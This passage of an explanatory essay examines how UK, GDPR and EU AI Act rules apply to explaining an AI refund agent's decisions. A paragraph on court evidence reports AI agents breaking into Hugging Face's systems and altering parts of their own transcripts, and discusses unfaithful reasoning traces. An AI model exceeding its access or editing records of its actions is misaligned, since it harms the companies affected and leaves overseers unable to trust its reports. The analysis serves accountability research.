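The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute now label the guidance as under review because the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025. The ICO says all the Act's provisions that affect data protection are in force. The distinction between process and outcome is still useful, but the guidance alone is not a reliable statement of current UK law.

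### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the EU set out what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this information didn't match the profiling that had led to the refusal.

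That court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice instead held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. For profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

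The words "actually applied" matter most here. "Equal weighting" is a plausible explanation for a credit score, but the Court held that if the actual profiling had produced a different result, the agency had to explain the difference. One can infer that an explanation must be faithful as well as readable, although the judgment doesn't discuss faithfulness in the technical sense or mention language models.

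If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This arrangement would suit AI agents, because a passenger could receive a short explanation while a court examined the protected material behind it, such as the agent's full instructions.

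### What the judgment would mean for the refund

It isn't certain that the GDPR right would cover the refund. The agent decided alone, and refusing money the airline owes under a contract is arguably a legal effect. The Austrian case doesn't establish that a sum as small as €10 a month is significant enough, because nobody had asked the Court of Justice that question.

If the right applies, handing over the whole reasoning trace or workflow record would probably not be enough, since either could amount to the detailed description of every step that the Court rejected. A short summary of the trace would be easier to read, but it might not describe what the agent "actually applied", and including the sentence "I have checked the rules" would make the explanation false.

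The Court's suggestion about changed data is easier to follow. In the Shapley value example, removing the basic economy fare cuts the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.3. The airline could tell the passenger that the agent would probably have approved her refund if she had bought a different fare. Because the airline cancelled her flight, the fare should have made no difference, so this explanation would also show her that the agent had misapplied the rule.

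Shapley values would serve her less well, because they don't predict the effect of removing one entry and they depend on a comparison that the airline chooses. An airline embarrassed by the complaints note could compare her with a customer who also had one, and the note would drop out of the explanation. Attribution scores can help the airline decide which entries to test, but the explanation it sends should come from repeated reruns.

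### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask for one when an organisation bases a decision about her on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that used the system, rather than the company that built it. The right can apply even if a person made the final decision, so it can cover cases that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't.

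Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, because it is outside the part of the Act that has been postponed. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the general date is unchanged. The amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which now apply to the systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus doesn't change it.

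However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The right formally applies already, but until December 2027 it is unclear which systems it covers, and a deployer could argue that it covers none yet. This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, and a court might read them differently.

Under the amended transitional rules, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Someone assessed by an old, unchanged credit-scoring system could therefore have a right to an explanation under the GDPR but not under Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

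Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Credit scoring is on the list, but an airline's refund agent probably isn't, so the passenger would have to rely on the GDPR or ordinary consumer law.

The following table shows what each kind of evidence could contribute under the three sets of rules. All entries are inferences from the wording of the rules.

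| Evidence | ICO outcome-based explanation | GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | A draft of the reasons, which the organisation must check | Leads to test; unlikely to be enough alone | The system's stated reasons, but not what a human decision-maker did with them |
| Attribution scores | Features that may have influenced the output | Candidates for a test with changed data | Possible evidence of the main elements |
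| Workflow record | The data used and the actions taken | Evidence of the procedure applied, if someone summarises it | Strong evidence of the system's role, if it also logs human steps |

### What readers can do with an explanation

All three sets of rules are based on the assumption that people can use the explanations they receive, but studies cast doubt on this. When Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg asked readers to identify which sentences in a trace affected later ones, the readers did little better than chance. Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed had no principled way to choose between conflicting attribution scores.

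Neither study measured whether an explanation made people trust a decision more, or whether that trust was justified. To find out, researchers would have to show people both correct and wrongful refusals and count how often they accepted each. An explanation that led people to accept more of both would help the airline but leave wrongly refused passengers worse off, and average satisfaction ratings would not show that harm.

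The risk is real because language models are good at writing reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites research in which people sometimes judged models' explanations stronger than reference explanations written by crowdworkers. It also cites experiments in which researchers secretly switched the outcome of a person's choice, and the person then gave convincing reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

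### Evidence in court

Courts routinely decide what someone intended without access to that person's brain. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts infer legal intent from conduct, or impute it, to allocate blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never simply been a report of inner mental states. They therefore propose treating an AI system as an agent without legal personality, whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable people or companies. Existing doctrines already do something similar, for example by making employers liable for what their employees do on the job.

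On this view, the airline would be responsible for the refusal whatever the model had computed. The reasoning trace might still be useful as circumstantial evidence, but the passenger's case wouldn't depend on whether the trace was faithful to that computation.

Other disputes depend on what the company could have foreseen and prevented. The law firm Jones Walker expects that a company won't escape liability merely by arguing that its system acted autonomously. The company would do better to show how it limited the agent's authority, which controls were in place and whether someone else had altered or misused the system. The relevant evidence includes access controls, approval steps, logs, test results and the configuration at the time. Most of this is part of what the ICO calls a process-based explanation. A workflow record adds what the agent did within the limits the company set.

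However, someone has to keep this evidence. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), American state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must preserve.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators worked mainly from transcripts and the agents' written reasoning. They could not query the main model involved, and their report contains no analysis of its activations. The agents had also altered small parts of some transcripts.

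A workflow record is independent evidence only if the agent can't edit it. Replays and model-level explanations require the same version of the model that the agent used. An airline that rents a model from a developer may control only the workflow record, so its contract would have to specify how long the developer keeps old versions.

O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, also start from that summer's incidents. They argue that AI systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers shouldn't make systems more capable if doing so makes them harder for people to scrutinise. This is compatible with Gervais and Nay's position. A court can attribute an agent's conduct to a company without reading the agent's reasoning, but attribution only settles who answers for the conduct. If the agent's reasoning is unreadable, the court loses some of the best evidence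 of whether the company should have noticed a problem earlier, or whether the agent's action was an accident or part of a longer plan. That loss would matter more for a break-in that took several days than for a refused refund, where the booking and the rule settle most of the dispute.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Wang proposes a general standard of crediting a model with the strongest claim the evidence supports. The proposal concerns language models that generate explanations of people's choices. It distinguishes predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it by identifying what produced it. Success at the first two doesn't establish the third, since a model could predict accurately and give persuasive rationales without identifying the cause.

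For a claim to explain a decision, Wang sets four requirements:

1. State exactly what the explanation is supposed to be right about.
2. Rule out weaker alternatives, such as a system that sees the decision and then invents a reason.
3. Use a test that suits the claim.
4. Limit the conclusion to the tasks, people and level of analysis tested.

The same standard can be applied to an AI system's own decisions, although Wang doesn't do so. Suppose the airline claims that the agent refused because of the fare. A second model that saw only the booking and the refusal would probably also write "Basic economy tickets are non-refundable", so finding that sentence in the trace doesn't show whether the fare was the real cause or an invented one. Changing the fare and rerunning the agent can show whether the fare affected the decision, but the result would apply only to this booking and this version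 of the agent.

Wang sets no numerical threshold, because a measure that suits one kind of claim may be irrelevant to another. This is reasonable for research, but in a dispute each side could choose the test that favours it. A regulator could reduce the problem by specifying the test in advance for each common type of decision, with the number of reruns and the entries to change.

The standard would also apply to research. Barez and colleagues found papers that present reasoning traces as a way to make systems interpretable, and those without causal tests would have to make a weaker claim. An airline that can't afford to test every refusal could also make a weaker claim. It could say "The agent gave the fare as its reason", which needs only the trace as evidence. It would need the reruns to say "The agent refused because of the fare".
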